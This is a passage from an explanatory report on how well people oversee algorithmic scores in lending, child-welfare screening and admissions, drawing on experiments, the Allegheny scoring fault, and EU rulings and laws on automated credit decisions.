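This kind of selective rejection would be a serious problem for oversight, because a reviewer's overrides would protect some applicants and harm others. But the experiment gives only weak evidence that staff treated the advice itself selectively. A banker who always picks the German and never reads the recommendation will agree more often with an AI that favours Germans than with one that doesn't. Preferences also had about the same influence whether staff had the biased AI, the fair AI or none. Staff seem to have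 applied their usual preferences throughout, with the advice changing their choices only slightly.

That result eases the worry that a fair AI's better information could help prejudiced bankers discriminate more precisely. Suppose a banker lends to a woman only if he expects her to repay at least 20 points more than a man. The woman would repay 110 and the man 100. Without an AI, the banker might wrongly guess that she would repay 125, and pick her. An accurate AI would show him that the gap is only 10, so he would pick the man. If this had happened in the experiment, preferences should have had more influence when staff had an AI, but they did not.

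Evidence from courts shows more directly that overrides can affect some groups more than others. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a risk score set the recommended conditions. Judges overrode the recommendation with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

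In 2019, before the Commission's experiment, Green and Chen ran laboratory experiments that included loan decisions. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, this work indicates that a risk score can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. Someone deciding on a loan might give more weight to the risk of default and less to what the money would do for the applicant. A score can therefore make predictions more accurate and still lead to decisions that undermine a policy's purpose.

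### What the bankers said afterwards

Staff rated the fair and biased AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Asking reviewers whether a system is fair would therefore not have exposed the biased AI. Participants who said they had relied on the AI also did not follow it more often than the others. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and that people have limited insight into their own decisions.

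The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and showed them how the recommendations worked. Several put their employer's policy before their own doubts. Some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One interviewee asked whose perspective the AI should take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

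This attitude helps explain the main result. The bankers' bonuses depended on repayment, and the biased AI picked borrowers who repaid about five points more than the fair AI's did. Someone who saw their job as earning money for the bank had no reason to resist its recommendations. The experiment tested whether staff would correct a bias on their own initiative when their pay gave them no reason to.

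Interviewees also believed they could judge an individual's circumstances better than an AI. They wanted details the screen didn't show, such as whether an applicant was married and what kind of housing they lived in. Seven of the interviewees, all Italian, later joined group workshops, where the finance staff asked for feedback on how earlier recommendations had turned out. Without that feedback, they couldn't learn when to trust the system or their own judgement.

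*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) calls for clearer guidelines on when to override an AI, and for continuous monitoring of the decisions people and AI make together. Guidelines help only if reviewers can recognise the cases they describe. Monitoring seems more promising for bias, since a bank can count how many Italians it approves even if no reviewer notices anything wrong.

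### What the experiment cannot show

A banker who chose badly in the experiment risked only a bonus of a few euros. At work, the same person might have to explain a bad loan to a manager, or a discriminatory refusal to a court. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful, but could also make them follow the AI more closely, because a mistake is easier to defend if the system recommended it. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

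The bankers made 12 choices without learning how any of them turned out, so they had no chance to improve. They also had to pick one of two strangers, whereas a real reviewer can refuse both applicants, lend both a smaller amount, or call to ask about a missed payment.

This lack of contact matters most because it made errors hard for the staff to notice. They knew almost nothing about an applicant that the AI didn't, so they could hardly ever spot an implausible output, meaning one that conflicts with what the reviewer knows about the case. They could see that the AI marked women down, but not that it was wrong about a particular woman. The child-welfare workers in the next section were given scores later known to be faulty, but they had other information to check them against.

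### Admissions officers and two equally good scores

A field experiment at a selective US university gives a more reassuring picture of experienced staff. Lee and colleagues used the same method to build two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission, training one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores, from 1 to 10, to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

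An applicant's score therefore depended partly on luck. If officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect either.

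The experiment found no systematic effect, but it can't rule out one large enough to matter to applicants. About 4 in 100 of these applicants were accepted when officers saw the lower score. The usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, and a rise of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

The officers also had far more information than the bankers did. They read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score mainly to help them decide where to focus. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off gives staff no similar chance to keep an arbitrary difference between two models from affecting who gets a loan.

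The admissions officers ignored a random difference between scores, but this does not show that they could spot a bad one. Both models were reasonable, and officers who never looked at the score would have produced the same result. The two experiments are more similar than they first appear, because neither the bankers nor the admissions officers changed their decisions much in response to a score. However, the bankers seem to have gained nothing by relying on their own judgement, since their choices were no better than chance.

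### Why a less detailed score can help

If reviewers use a score poorly, the lender can change what they see. In Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment, described earlier, evaluators made better decisions when they had both more information and the machine's explanations. The Commission's experiment suggests that explanations alone aren't enough, because bank staff with an AI saw a grade for every fact but did no better than those without one.

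Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested the effect of giving people less detail about an AI's score. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications, and paid them $0.10 for each correct decision. One group had no AI and another saw the AI's exact score. Three other groups learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 per cent, depending on the group.

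The group with the line at 50 did best, getting about four more decisions right in every 100 than people who saw the exact score, and six more than people with no AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than the exact-score group. People who saw the exact score got about ten fewer decisions right in every 100 than someone using the information perfectly would, so the simpler signal closed 40 per cent of that gap.

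Surprisingly, removing information can improve decisions. Consider a hypothetical loan officer who distrusts the AI and approves only applicants whose exact score is at least 60, although anyone above 50 is more likely than not to repay. She would refuse an applicant who scored 55. If 100 such people applied, refusing them would be correct 45 times and approving them 55 times.

Now her screen shows only "above 50". She can't distinguish an applicant at 55 from one at 85, and she knows that many people in this group are good risks, so she approves them all. She makes ten more correct decisions on those 100 applicants without trusting the AI any more. The same happens below 50, where an officer who is too generous towards someone at 45 will refuse him once he is grouped with people at 20.

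The line has to be in the right place. With a line at 70, the screen would group the applicant at 55 with people who are unlikely to repay, giving the officer more reason to refuse. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single line is roughly where someone relying on the AI alone would start to approve. In their experiment that was 50 per cent, because a correct approval and a correct refusal earned the same bonus. For the invented bank at the start of this report, which breaks even when about 5.3 in 100 accounts go bad, the line would be at a 94.7 per cent chance of repayment.

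Men and women did equally well without AI help, but men improved nearly four times as much with it because they were more willing to rely on the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong's model predicts that choosing a line for each person from their past decisions would add another 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, but a bank would first have to collect enough decisions from each reviewer.

### When the missing detail matters

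The simpler signal worked in a setting where people's own reading of the application did not help to predict repayment once they knew the AI's score. The best strategy was therefore to follow the AI every time. Hiding the exact score brought people closer to doing that, but letting the AI decide alone would have done better still.

A reviewer with extra information may need to see the exact score, not just that it is "above 50". Suppose Daniel's employer is closing his plant, which lowers his chance of repaying by 20 percentage points. If the AI had put that chance at 95 per cent, it would now be 75, and approving him would still be right under the experiment's rules. If the AI had put it at 55, it would now be 35, and the reviewer should refuse.

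More information helped in one experiment and less detail helped in the other, perhaps because Lu and Zhang gave evaluators more material to reason with, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong removed precision that their participants were using badly. A lender could do both by showing reviewers a simple signal alongside a fuller application, but it would need to test whether they then noticed the exceptions that matter.

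A simpler signal also doesn't make the AI fairer. It improved decisions by getting people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. If the Commission's bankers had seen only "recommended" or "not recommended" from the biased AI, without the minus sign beside "Italian", they might have followed it more often and lent to fewer Italians.

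## Noticing a wrong score: the Allegheny child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could check a score against other information, which the Commission's bankers could not do. They heard the caller's account and could open the family's records. For a time, a technical fault put some wrong scores on their screens. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. It notes that such faults are common, but that organisations rarely disclose them as the county did.

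### The tool and the fault

The hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a later paper on the same service. For most calls, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means having a social worker investigate. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items in public records, including past contact with welfare services, criminal justice and behavioural health.

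Two models estimate, for each child, the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance that somebody will call about the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a number from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest number for any child on the call. A high score is therefore a warning, unlike a high credit score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, the worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

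Faulty database queries returned zero for some facts that were in the records, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. Some inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, for instance when staff learned that a different adult was the suspected abuser. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from the proper data. In their study, the "correct" score is the one the tool would have produced with the right inputs, whether or not it was accurate for that child. They used 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation.

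### What staff did with wrong scores

Overall, staff screened in about 45 per cent of calls before and after they started using the tool, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it can. But they chose different families after that, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Group of calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
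| Correct score called for the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff went against the tool more often when it was wrong. They screened in calls scored 11 to 15 twice as often when the score should have been higher, and they were more willing to overrule a mandatory label when it was wrongly applied, even though this meant going to a supervisor.

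Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on a flag that other information contradicts. The hotline staff avoided many mistakes of the first kind. The evidence on the second is weaker, because scores that were too high made a clear difference to their decisions only in the top band. This may be because a worker could find the missing fact in the records when a query wrongly returned zero, while a score that was too high might not give the worker anything specific to check.

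The social workers who visited the families provided a partly independent check. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for 15 per cent of the others. Nobody visited the families that staff screened out, so the study can't show how many children staff wrongly left without an investigation.

### Noticing a mistake or ignoring the score

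These figures don't prove that staff recognised a faulty score when they saw one. A worker who never looked at the score and decided from the call and the records alone would also appear to correct the tool's mistakes. Among families whose displayed score is 11 to 15, those with a higher correct score have more trouble in their records, so she would screen in more of them.

Staff began to screen in many more of the highest-risk calls in the month the tool arrived, so as a whole they did not ignore it. But among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the rise from 58 to 71 per cent came from what the screen showed, the share should have stayed closer to 58 per cent for calls with misleadingly low scores.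 Perhaps the new tool prompted staff to read the records more carefully for every call. There may also have been too few calls with very low scores to measure their rate well.

Staff who ignore every score get no benefit from the accurate ones, even though they avoid being misled by the bad ones. The Allegheny staff seem to have benefited from the tool. The share of investigations that ended without the agency taking on the family fell from 63 per cent before the tool to 56 per cent afterwards, though other changes at the agency over that time could have contributed.

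De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the staff's success mainly to their continued access to the call and the original records. The fault affected the figures that went into the score, but not the records system that workers could search themselves. Staff also had time to look, and they had learned the job before the score was introduced, so they knew how to read a raw file. The study leaves open whether people hired after 2016 would do as well.

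### Review as a detection problem

Looking for wrong scores is the same kind of task as looking for tumours on X-rays. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing it with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on given evidence). A reviewer who objects to every score will catch every error, but she has no sensitivity because she objects to the correct scores too.

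Suppose software makes 1,000 credit decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones but mistakenly overturns 10 per cent of the correct ones. She fixes 30 decisions and introduces 95 new errors. Although she catches most of the software's mistakes, the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, she helps only when she fixes more decisions than she spoils. If she fixes 30 wrong decisions and the other 950 are correct, her false-alarm rate must be below 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2 per cent. More generally, if a share *p* of decisions is wrong and she catches a share *h* of those, her false-alarm rate must be below *h* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). More accurate software makes *p* smaller, which lowers this limit.

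Telling her to be more cautious has limited benefit, because she will then miss more real errors too. The standard version of the theory assumes that the strength of the evidence of error follows one bell curve for correct decisions and another, shifted towards stronger evidence, for wrong ones. Under that assumption, a reviewer with her sensitivity would do best to overturn decisions only on very strong evidence. She would then catch about 12 per cent of the wrong decisions and overturn 0.4 per cent of the correct ones, fixing six errors and introducing three or four. She would need better information to do much better than this.

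She could also do better if somebody chose her cases. With her original rates of 60 and 10 per cent, she reduces the number of errors whenever more than one in seven of the decisions she sees is wrong. A lender that can pick out suspicious applications and refer only those may therefore benefit from her review, even if she would do harm by checking every application.

The costs are rarely equal, however. At this report's invented bank, a good account earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,800. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are approvals, and the 50 wrong ones are for people who will default. The reviewer saves 30 × $1,800 = $54,000 by reversing 30 of those, and gives up 95 × $100 = $9,500 by reversing 95 good approvals. If the decisions are instead refusals, and 50 of the people refused would have repaid while the other 950 would have defaulted, she gains $3,000 and loses $171,000. Both cases are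 exaggerated, since nobody can identify future defaulters that well and most people just below a typical cut-off would repay. But they show why a bank may welcome a second look at its approvals and resist one at its refusals. The calculation leaves out applicants' own losses, which are a stronger reason to review refusals than approvals.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The rates in the example are invented, but Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured real ones in a different field. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

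The reviewers caught 44 per cent of the 26 valid planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors, 41 per cent of the medium ones and 55 per cent of the largest. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, so the average reviewer raised about 11 justified objections and 8 unjustified ones. At the same rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 credit decisions would fix 22 wrong decisions and spoil 95 correct ones.

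Hotline staff overturned 43 per cent of the mandatory labels shown by mistake. They screened out about 29 per cent of the calls that should have had the label, whether or not it appeared. The 14-point gap suggests that staff were only modestly sensitive to whether a call warranted the label, but it probably understates how well they did. A family whose correct score was 17 is much like one with 18, and investigating that family may have been the right decision even though the label was wrong.

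A lender can work out its own rates only if it records more than the number of overrides. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends counting four outcomes of review: errors corrected, errors accepted, correct outputs needlessly changed, and unclear cases passed to someone else. To count accepted errors, the lender has to recheck a sample of the decisions that the reviewer did not change.

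### Errors that show in a single file

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, explains why a reviewer may miss a mistake even when a clue exists. She has to be able to get to the clue in time, notice it, and understand what it means. Three kinds of mistake leave clues that a person can find in a single credit application.

Two inputs may contradict each other. If a dental nurse's recorded income is €31,000 a month, somebody has probably typed an extra zero. A reviewer who knows what dental nurses earn can see this without knowing anything about default rates.

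The score may also conflict with the file. Daniel, the invented applicant, would lose 20 points if his bank failed to report his card limit, but a reviewer with his card statement could see how much of his credit he used. This case is the closest match to the Allegheny fault, where the records contained facts that the score had left out.

Finally, the score may change sharply after a trivial edit. Suppose a clerk corrects the spelling of an applicant's street and the score falls from 140 to 75. Spelling doesn't affect whether someone repays, so the new address may have matched the applicant to a stranger's credit file. A reviewer will notice the change only if the system keeps the earlier score, and the European bank's official records did not.

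In all three cases the reviewer checks a fact that somebody can establish today. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar distinction between diagnosis, where people can in principle know the truth, and prognosis, where even a perfect reviewer will sometimes be wrong. A reviewer who identifies an income figure as a typing error is making a diagnosis, while one who predicts that an applicant will repay despite the score is making a prognosis. Meehl's evidence against experts concerns prognosis, so it gives no reason to stop people from checking the inputs.

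### Errors that nobody can see one case at a time

Suppose a software update adds five points to every score at the invented bank. Someone who should score 127 now scores 132 and gets a loan. Nothing in the file looks odd, because both scores are reasonable for such a person. Yet the bank loses $1,400 on every hundred such loans.

The bank can find the mistake only by comparing many cases. Among borrowers with displayed scores of 130 to 134, 6 in 100 will now default instead of 5. The bank needs about 4,000 such loans to have a good chance of telling that increase from bad luck, and it has to wait to see which ones default. Watching the scores is much quicker, since a sudden five-point rise in the average would stand out within days at a busy lender. The Allegheny fault was similarly visible in the data, because some facts came back as zero far more often than they should have.

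Discrimination can be equally hard to see, as in the Commission's experiment. Langer and colleagues add that a reviewer looking for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no agreed error to detect. Everyone knows about a shock such as the pandemic, but a reviewer can't tell from any single file how far it has changed the odds of repayment.

Reviewers also miss errors that appear in every source they consult. If a credit bureau wrongly records a default, an underwriter who checks the bureau's report will find a default that fits the low score. If Allegheny's records system had contained the same zeros that went into the score, staff would have had only the call to check the score against.

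People may notice individual errors without finding their common cause. When a hotline worker screened in a family despite a wrongly low score, the next family's score could still be wrong for the same reason. To find the cause, a lender would need to collect its reviewers' overrides and look for a pattern, such as a cluster of complaints about missing card limits.

### Showing reviewers how the model works

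The Allegheny tool displayed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if workers had seen the inputs, they might have discovered the fault, but they might also have trusted that summary and stopped opening the original records.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found support for the second possibility. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat, but only some could see the model's formula.

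The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. That worked well for ordinary flats but gave far too high a price for an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the $350,000 figure made estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though they were better placed to spot the mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they met the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's price. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's price, and seeing the formula again made no clear difference.

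A lender could copy both measures by having reviewers record their own view before they see the score and by flagging unusual applications. Accurate flagging would be harder than in the experiment, where the researchers knew which flats were odd because they had invented them. The participants were also members of the public paid a flat fee, so experienced underwriters might use a formula better.

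Newer experiments show that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people an AI's answers to ten questions, four of which were wrong, and counted how often they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. On logic questions from the US law-school entrance test, they did so 27.5 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 47.5 per cent when they also saw its written reasoning. On visual puzzles, people who saw written reasoning corrected only 16.2 per cent of the errors, the lowest figure of any group. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups on the visual puzzles were not statistically significant.

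One possible reason is that a reader can follow a written argument and find the bad step, but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern. This would fit the loan experiment in *The Power of Disagreement*, where seeing an algorithm's reasons helped people most when the reasons did not fit together. A scorecard's list of points is not a written argument, and a reviewer can check it only if she also has the facts behind each entry. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as they did for participants who read or viewed them in an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

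### Harsh scores and warnings

Reviewers may also treat the same error differently depending on whom it hurts. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI had.

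When the mark was too low, teachers left a larger error if they thought the mark came from an AI rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the remaining error was 22 per cent larger, though the raw averages, 1.58 points for an AI's mark and 1.38 for a colleague's, differ by only about 14 per cent. When the mark was too high, its supposed source made no clear difference. On average, teachers removed only about half of a three-point error that they could have found by counting.

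In lending, a score that is too low corresponds to a wrongful refusal, so this result should worry refused applicants more than banks. The result may not hold for every kind of reviewer. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh and follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

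Warnings are easy to give, but their benefit is difficult to judge. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who had heard that the AI made errors reported noticing some, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had not. People who expect errors may become better at detecting them (greater sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or only more willing to report them (a change in response bias). To tell which, a lender would also have to count false alarms.

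### What carries over to a lender

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The hotline staff appear to have had all four, while many of the lending staff described earlier lacked at least one.

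Front-desk staff at the German banks lacked the power, the Commission's bankers lacked the knowledge, and the European bank's loan officers, whose bonuses depended on loan volume, often lacked the right intentions. Tired underwriters at the Chinese small-business lender did not have enough self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define to include the ability to stay attentive.

The two features that mattered most in Allegheny were a source of information separate from the score and the authority to act on that information, and a lender can copy both. Requiring a supervisor's approval may be worth copying too, since it did not stop staff from overturning many wrong labels and it leaves a record the bank can check. But a lender may struggle to find an equally good second source. A car-loan underwriter works mostly from the application and the bureau report, which also feed the score. The nearest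 equivalent to the hotline call is a conversation with the applicant, who wants the loan and so may not be neutral.

Hotline workers also decided every call in the study themselves, with the score as advice. In automated lending, most applications never reach a person, so nobody can notice a wrong approval or refusal unless a rule refers the case. The agency could also carry out only a limited number of investigations, so each one that staff added left less room for others. A lender has no such built-in limit, and staff paid by volume could override every refusal they dislike.

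### Loan staff and altered statements

Bank statements, payslips and tax forms can give a lender a second source, provided they are genuine. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced staff notice when such documents are not genuine. They gave three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors a package each of 42 to 47 financial documents from a supposed applicant. They asked them to review it as they would at work, and to note and explain any problems, including doubts about authenticity. The researchers had altered every document but did not tell the participants.

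The three returned 132 judgements and marked the document as clear in 115 of them. Ren and colleagues checked the reasons for the other 17 against the genuine originals. In 14 cases, or 10.6 per cent of all judgements, the concern rested on a real alteration. The three had called the document suspicious in 12 of these cases and asked for more information in two. The remaining three concerns were about features of the genuine documents, such as a large transfer that had really taken place.

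Reviewers made all 14 successful judgements by comparing details that should have agreed, not by looking at a page's appearance. The comparison was much harder when the details were in separate documents. Reviewers reported a concern of this kind in 9 of the 23 documents that contradicted themselves, but in only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another document in the package and not themselves.

Three reviewers are far too few to show how well the profession would do, and each saw a different package. The test included no untouched documents, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for the whole task and could not contact the bank or employer named on a document, though a real lender might. The researchers work for a company that sells fraud-detection software, so they have an interest in a low figure.

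If the 10.6 per cent figure were typical, a reviewer would catch about five of the 50 wrong decisions in the earlier example, and would do more harm than good if she overturned more than 0.6 per cent of the correct ones. Software could take over the comparing, since it can consistently check every detail in a package against every other. A person would still have to ask about the mismatches, because honest applicants can have them too, for example if they have moved house or hold several accounts. Documents that match can still be fake, so for an important decision the lender would have to confirm them with whoever issued them.

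## The right to have a person look again: the SCHUFA judgment and later law

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

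OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that a score can itself be an automated decision. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a barristers' chambers, describes this as the first judgment on the scope of the EU's main rule about automated decisions.

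### Why a score counts as a decision

That rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court split this into three conditions.

The Court first considered whether a credit score is a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the word was broad enough to cover the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.

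The CJEU could more easily settle whether the decision was solely automated, because SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data. It considered how the bank used the score only under the last condition, a significant effect. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

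The ruling closed a legal gap that had affected OQ. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever makes it. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information. The bank might have owed it but could not have provided it, because lenders generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores.

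Once a score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scores, and seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the German judges, so it did not decide whether the scoring was lawful.

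The ruling also leaves open how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Suppose two banks buy the same scores. One refuses 98 in 100 applicants below its cut-off, while the other has underwriters read every file and refuses 60 in 100. The score would almost certainly be a decision at the first bank, but perhaps not at the second. Having an underwriter sign every refusal at the first bank would not change this, because the score would still determine nearly all of them. A bureau's legal duties therefore depend partly on how its customers use its scores.

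In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) take the judgment to mean that a lender's decision is still automated if an employee merely accepts the system's recommendation. That is a sensible reading of Article 22, but it goes beyond what the Court decided. The Court classified the bureau's score and did not rule on the bank's refusal.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

The next case concerned what a refused applicant is entitled to know. A mobile-phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

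An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what she would need. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company was also to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

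In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

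Such an explanation could be short for Ruth, the invented applicant who scored 125 when she needed 130. She would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years, or if she had not missed a payment. She would then know that it was worth telling the bank about her hospital stay. Daniel, whose bank had failed to report his card limit, would learn that he had lost points for using over 70 per cent of his credit, and could see at once that the figure was wrong.

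An explanation of this kind is less useful when the fault is in the scorecard. If a software error took five points from everybody, Ruth's explanation would still look reasonable. She might also be given an explanation that did not describe the real calculation, as CK seems to have been. The Court said CK was entitled to see the profile the phone company had relied on and to have the difference between the two results explained.

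Companies often refuse such requests by claiming that the method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The ruling also barred Austria from keeping a general rule that trade secrets override such requests.

CK's case also shows how little a right may help someone who has to enforce it alone. Her dispute was about €120 a year. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling. SCHUFA's published formula saves people much of this trouble.

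### Review under the new consumer-credit directive

Explaining a decision does not oblige a lender to reconsider it. When a solely automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. But lenders can argue that their decisions are not solely automated. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) avoids that argument because its Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data.

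A consumer in that position can get a clear explanation of the assessment from the lender, give their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants that it used automated processing and how they can contest the result. It also can't base an assessment only on someone's credit history.

The European Union (2023) states in the directive's preamble that a review need not lead to credit. Under Article 18, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who felt sorry for Ruth would therefore still have to conclude, before approving the loan, that given her hospital stay she was a better risk than her score implied.

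If a reviewer wrongly approves a loan, the lender cannot later cancel it because it carried out the assessment badly, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. This protects borrowers, but it also gives a cautious reviewer a reason to uphold the refusal. The article sets no deadline for a review and does not require the reviewer to be independent of whoever made the original decision.

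EU countries had to pass the necessary national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Justizausschusses* (2026). Austria and Germany both missed the 2025 deadline. Austria's lower house passed its act on 21 May 2026. Germany published its own, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), on 18 May, and it takes effect on 20 November 2026. The Hamburg financial-services research institute iff (2026) thinks the new rules could lead to more careful lending but says it remains to be seen how well they protect consumers in practice.

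### What the AI Act requires of lenders

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them. It does not give a refused applicant a review. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected results, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires the lender to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

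These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that before anyone uses a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness, they must also assess its impact on fundamental rights.

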